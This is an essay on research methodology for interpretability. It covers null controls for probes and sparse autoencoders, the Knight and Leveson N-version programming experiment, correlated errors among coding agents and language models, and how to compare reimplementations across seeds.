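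Controls can also test for one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will make another run succeed when copied into it. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a lead that position alone can't explain.

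### Random weights in the model

Another null control keeps the data and labels but destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to test maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. The maps from some methods did, but Guided Backpropagation produced much the same map even after the higher layers had become random. Even when correctly implemented, it mostly traced edges in the image, so a convincing map was little evidence of how the classifier reached its decision.

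Heap and colleagues applied this idea to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on several versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the trained model, another had its weights from before training, and two had weights redrawn at random. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the explanation to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens.

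The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in smaller ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

A scorer that rated every latent highly would also have produced the overlap. Heap and colleagues ruled this out with another control, which kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise. Scores fell close to chance, so the scorer did give low scores to latents with no consistent meaning.

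The latents from random models really were easy to explain, because they often fired on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". A random network still processes the same token in a similar way each time, and an SAE can detect that. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The explanation score had not shown this difference. Loss recovered doesn't help here, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

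### Random directions in the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They froze the decoder at random directions, froze the encoder at random weights, or let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

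| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The researchers go too far in concluding that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They compare trained SAEs with the best baseline on each metric, but no single baseline does well on all of them. In their significance tests, trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing.

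The SAE with the nearly fixed decoder is also not a pure null control, because its latents can still learn a great deal. Its decoder directions can have the form $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction orthogonal to $r$. If $u$ is a real feature, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for typical random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder can also learn freely.

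The completely frozen decoder is a fairer test, and its results depend on the metric. On sparse probing, where guessing scores 0.5, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the frozen SAE scored 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. A high probing score is therefore weak evidence that training found the concept.

The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it leaves every fact unchanged, including the intended one. The frozen decoder improved on that baseline by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did.

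An apparently failed training run supports this reading. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen baseline explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, which suggests that its latents did nothing useful. It still scored 0.485 on editing, while fully trained SAEs on the same model scored only about 0.53. The similar scores mainly show that neither the SAEs nor the baselines edited facts well.

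A control in Google DeepMind's 2024 update gave a clearer result. Smith took random directions and used an optimisation algorithm to find a good sparse combination of them for each activation. Loss recovered was much lower than when the same algorithm used an SAE's directions, so the learned directions mattered, at least on that measure.

### Reading a failed control

If a method still scores high when there should be nothing to find, the cause may be a bug. Suppose a programmer wants the one latent out of 16,000 that best predicts a yes-or-no label, but accidentally uses the 20 test examples to choose it. In a control where the labels are coin flips and each latent fires at random half the time, about three latents will still agree with at least 18 of the 20 labels, so the control's accuracy will be 90% or more. Choosing the latent on the training examples alone brings the control back to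 about 50%, and the method's score on the real labels will probably fall too.

Code with a bug can also pass a control. In the off-by-one error described earlier, the language model has already received the token that the probe should predict. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between token and label, so accuracy falls to chance and the code looks correct. Testing the probe on a model with random weights would expose the leak. Even a random network's activations usually reveal the current token, so the probe would still predict the supposed next token almost perfectly, which should not be possible with an untrained model.

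If nobody finds a bug, the control may still contain a signal, as with the random parts of speech, where activations reveal the word. If it doesn't, the metric probably doesn't measure what the researchers claimed. In the tests by Heap and colleagues, correct code gave high scores to latents that recognised single words. The scores accurately measured how easily someone can explain a latent, but they didn't show that the language model had learned anything. Correcting such a mistake means changing the claim or the metric.

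### When a better baseline removes the advantage

A method can pass its null controls and still offer no improvement over a simpler method, because these controls don't compare the two. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with ordinary probes trained on the activations. The tests included conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce data, noisy labels or few examples of one class.

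SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve on the best results from those methods alone. SAEs also seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor labels in datasets, and for probes that use several tokens. The researchers then built suitable baselines without SAEs and got similar results.

A probe that reads several tokens can use evidence from anywhere in a text, so it has an advantage over one that reads only the last token, whether or not it uses an SAE. To find out what the SAE contributes, both probes must be able to read the same tokens. The SAE probes' advantage disappeared without any correction to the SAE code. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem, because the SAE probes had found real information and their accuracy would have dropped to chance, as it should.

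## How much agreement between implementations proves

When a rewritten program reproduces a published gain, readers usually conclude that the original code was correct. They assume that two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Computer scientists tested this assumption in the 1980s because engineers were beginning to rely on it in aircraft and railway signalling.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

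In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong. In two early trials, researchers counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they could not have noticed a shared error.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

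The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

To see how many joint failures to expect by chance, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of version $i$. If failures are independent, the probability $P$ that two or more versions fail on one input is 1 minus the probabilities of no failure and of exactly one:

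$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j)$$

If failures were independent, a million inputs would produce about 126 joint failures at the measured failure rates. The observed number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above expectation. More than 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

A second version would still have been useful. The published counts imply that, for a randomly chosen failure, a randomly chosen other version failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time. This is 26 times the average failure rate, but comparing the two versions would have exposed the other 98% of failures. The 98% figure doesn't carry over to interpretability, where researchers usually compare two programs on a single experiment.

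About half of the 45 faults involved two or more versions. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer with limited precision may treat the cosines of different angles as equal. Angles of 179.99° and 180° differ in the fifth digit, while their cosines differ only in the eighth. Other students, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180° as well as 0°. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had helped to debug.

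### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They said that the student programs were small and casually written, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment, six teams had written flight-control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. The critics concluded that a more disciplined process could largely prevent shared errors.

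Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that the other experiment counted identical faults without testing whether versions failed on the same inputs. Different faults can also cause joint failures, and in their own programs, mistakes in seemingly unrelated places often made different versions fail on the same input. They also argued that the other experiment's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the six programs were practically the same.

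According to the reply, a NASA group that included one of the critics had collected similar data from 20 other programs and also rejected independence. This counters the charge that the result came from one careless class, but not the objection about size, since all these programs were short. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the problem they had studied. Their programs had a few hundred lines each, and SAE code can be similarly short, so size is less of an obstacle to applying the lesson there.

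### The same mistake in ghost-gradient code

*A note on ghost grads* reports that "a couple of independent implementations" of ghost gradients, a technique that trains dead latents to predict an SAE's reconstruction error, contained the same subtle mistake. The code added the decoder bias to the dead latents' output, even though the reconstruction already includes that bias.

Suppose one entry of an activation is 10, the decoder bias contributes 3 and the live latents contribute 5. The reconstruction is 8, so the dead latents should supply the missing 2 (ignoring scaling factors). If the code adds the bias of 3 to their output, they can reach 2 only by supplying −1, so training pushes them in the wrong direction. The mistake is easy to make because reusing the SAE's ordinary decoding function adds the bias automatically. Two programs with this bug could agree closely on how well ghost gradients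 work and both be wrong. The note gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The note also contains an error that other programmers could copy. It defines a latent as dead if the product of its encoder weights and the activation is negative on all inputs, which omits the encoder bias. A latent whose product is always 3 and whose bias is −5 never fires, but this definition does not count it as dead.

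Two programs can come to contain the same error in several ways:

| What the programs share | How the error gets into both | How to make the rewrite more independent |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous or wrong description | Both programmers copy a misprint or fill a gap in the same way | Derive the equations again and ask the original team about gaps |
| Copied code | The new program keeps old lines, often for loading data or scoring | Find out which files are really new |
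| A common library | Both programs inherit a bug in it, or misread its output in the same way | Repeat part of the experiment with another library |
| Similar AI models as programmers | Both models make the same mistake at a difficult step | Have a person or a very different model write that step |

Anthropic's misprinted range for starting weights could have caused an error of the first kind in every program that followed it. An error of the third kind could have affected anyone whose code took the first item of a layer's output after Hugging Face changed its `transformers` library.

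### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI agents make it easy to implement a method many times, but the implementations may share errors. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with agents in place of students. They combined five coding tools with 23 language models and three programming languages, which gave 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

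More than half of the 48 programs made no errors on a million inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121 pairs the programs came from different coding tools. Changing the programming language did not eliminate shared failures either.

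Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so it needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the one through all three has a radius of 13. For some triangles the two circles are the same, so a short test can miss the mistake.

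Ron and colleagues also found an ambiguity in the specification that Knight and Leveson had considered sound. The specification leaves open which of two equivalent angles a program should compute, and with limited precision the choice can change the answer.

A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It could not correct a mistake that two of the three shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. None of the 11 accepted programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed at all, so a mistake that some of today's agents share is not necessarily one that they all make.

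Evidence from multiple-choice tests covers many more models but is less directly about code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
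| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Using two strong models therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In the same study, a model used as a judge overrated weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer could approve faulty code for the same reason.

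These percentages leave out the questions that only one model got wrong, so they overstate how often a second model would repeat the first one's error. If one model makes 100 errors, a second model is also wrong on 40 of those questions, and the two give the same answer on 60% of the 40, then the second model has repeated 24 of the 100 errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to this 24% rate, dividing the number of identical wrong answers by the number of comparisons in which at least one model was wrong.

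When many models give the same "wrong" answer, the test itself may be flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions from the MMLU-Pro test that all 37 models in the study got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 chose the same answer on each of six others. The paper attributes this agreement to flaws in the test. Similarly, if several separate reimplementations agree with each other but not with the published result, the bug may be in the original code.

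### What a successful rewrite is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a published gain is an artefact, meaning that an error produced it. If the gain is real, a careful rewrite will reproduce it 90% of the time. If it is an artefact, a rewrite will reproduce it with some smaller probability $r$, because the new code would need an error with the same effect. After a successful rewrite, the chance of an artefact is

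$$P(\text{artefact} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.3\,r}{0.3\,r + 0.7 \times 0.9}$$

| How often an artefact reproduces ($r$) | Chance of artefact after a success | Chance of artefact after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 80% |
| 20% | 9% | 77% |
| 50% | 19% | 68% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

With truly separate code, $r$ might be 5%, and a successful reproduction almost rules out an artefact. If the two programs share a description, a library and perhaps an AI model, $r$ might be 50%, and the chance of an artefact falls only from 30% to 19%. In the last row, an artefact reproduces as often as a real gain, so the researcher learns nothing from the rewrite.

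More rewrites help only if they don't all share the same error. At $r = 50\%$, about five successes would bring the chance of an artefact down to 2%, but only if each rewrite had an independent chance of avoiding the error. If five programmers copy the same misprint and the first reproduces the artefact, the other four probably will too. A single rewrite by someone who derives the equations again could be stronger evidence than all five.

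Nobody can look up $r$ for a particular method, so it remains a judgement. The size of the reproduced effect can help. If the original gain was 0.043 and the rewrite gives 0.042, the two programs probably computed the same thing, though both could be wrong. If the rewrite gives 0.010, it has reproduced the direction of the gain but leaves most of its size unexplained.

### When two correct runs disagree

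A rewrite's failure to reproduce a gain does not prove that there was a bug. Even in the table's first row, one in five of the gains that fail to reproduce is real. Correct programs can disagree because of something as small as the order of their arithmetic. In an earlier version of the missile experiment, rounding differences made correct programs look faulty. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all the students the same function for comparing numbers.

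With SAEs, the random starting weights cause much larger differences. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M with the same code and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

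Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared between runs with different seeds. In a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The seed mattered less for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, and longer training increased the overlap. Many unshared latents were still easy to interpret, so a latent that appears in only one run is not necessarily a mistake.

A shared seed can also make results look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and the shared seed probably contributed to its good matches.

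Counting missing latents often overstates how much they matter. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in the seed. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing latents from the smaller group hardly reduced the variance explained, even when the researchers removed four times as many as they did from the larger group.

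This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that nearly all of the 50 most influential latents for GPT-2 failed to recur. But Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents at random from each group, so their result describes typical latents and may not hold for the few with the largest effects.

They also found that the unstable latents of different runs span much the same part of the activation space. Suppose three latents in one run point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another run point along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three dimensions, but no latent in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other. If latents were compared one pair at a time with a threshold of 0.7, no pair would count as a match.

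### Comparing scores over several seeds

Since correct code gives different latents on every run, a researcher who checks a rewrite should train several SAEs with each program and compare the spread of their scores. In this invented example, the numbers are loss recovered in percent:

| Program | Five seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8, 96.9, 97.0, 97.1, 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Rewrite A | 96.7, 96.9, 97.0, 97.1, 97.3 | 97.0 |
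| Rewrite B | 95.9, 96.1, 96.2, 96.3, 96.5 | 96.2 |

Someone who ran each program once might have got 97.2 from the original and 96.7 from rewrite A, and searched for a bug that does not exist. Rewrite B's best run is worse than the original's worst, so the seed is unlikely to explain the difference. If the published claim is that a new method beats an old one, the researcher should run these checks on both methods and compare the gap between the methods across implementations.

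Part of the spread may come from the scoring code, and the researcher can measure that part by scoring one SAE several times. When Chanin compared variants of Matryoshka SAEs, most SAEBench metrics differed more between training seeds and between checkpoints of one run than between the variants. When scores vary that much, overlapping results are weak evidence that two programs agree, because a bug's effect could be smaller than the noise.

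Matching scores can also hide a difference in training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. At 25 or 50 million tokens, loss recovered was generally very close to its value at 500 million. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 29% of the latents at 50 million tokens, and 2% at 5 million, strictly matched those at 500 million. Comparing loss recovered might miss a data-loading bug that discarded nine-tenths of the activations.

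Researchers can use the overlap between latents as one more score to help detect such a bug. Suppose two runs of the original code with different seeds share 42% of their latents on average. If a run of the original and one of the rewrite also share about 42%, the rewrite differs from the original no more than another seed would. If they share only 10%, something in the training probably differs, even if the reconstruction is equally good.

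### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When the scores of two programs clearly differ, the researcher can swap one stage at a time between them. Both programs must save their results after each stage in a form the other can read. In an invented example, the original scores 96% of variance explained and the rewrite only 70%. Each score is averaged over several seeds, and the collecting stage also saves the activations used for scoring.

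| Collecting activations | Training | Scoring | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewrite | rewrite | rewrite | 70% |
| rewrite | rewrite | original | 70% |
| rewrite | original | rewrite | 71% |
| original | rewrite | rewrite | 95% |
| original | original | original | 96% |

Only the exchange in the first column closes the gap, so the cause is how the programs collect activations. The researcher can compare the saved vectors for one short text. If the original has 128 vectors and the rewrite has 127, the rewrite has dropped a token. As in the first-token example, keeping a first token with a very large activation can raise the score this much without improving the SAE. The exchange shows where the programs differ, but the researcher has to check the paper's description to determine which one is right.

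Swapping the scoring code first saves time because it requires no training. Swapping the training code takes the most compute, since each combination has to be trained with several seeds.

Sometimes no single exchange closes the gap. The programs may differ in two stages, or one stage may depend on another, as when the original training code needs activations that the original collection code has already rescaled. It helps to repeat the test in the other direction, starting from the original and inserting one stage of the rewrite at a time. This also reveals two errors that offset each other, because replacing only one of the faulty stages moves the score further from the correct value.

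The same approach works within a stage if the programmer can turn each correction on and off separately. Knight and Leveson did this with their corrections for all 45 faults, so they could attribute failures to particular faults. They found that one version had failed 231 times and another 37 times because of the same forgotten 180° angle. The first version failed every time the second did.
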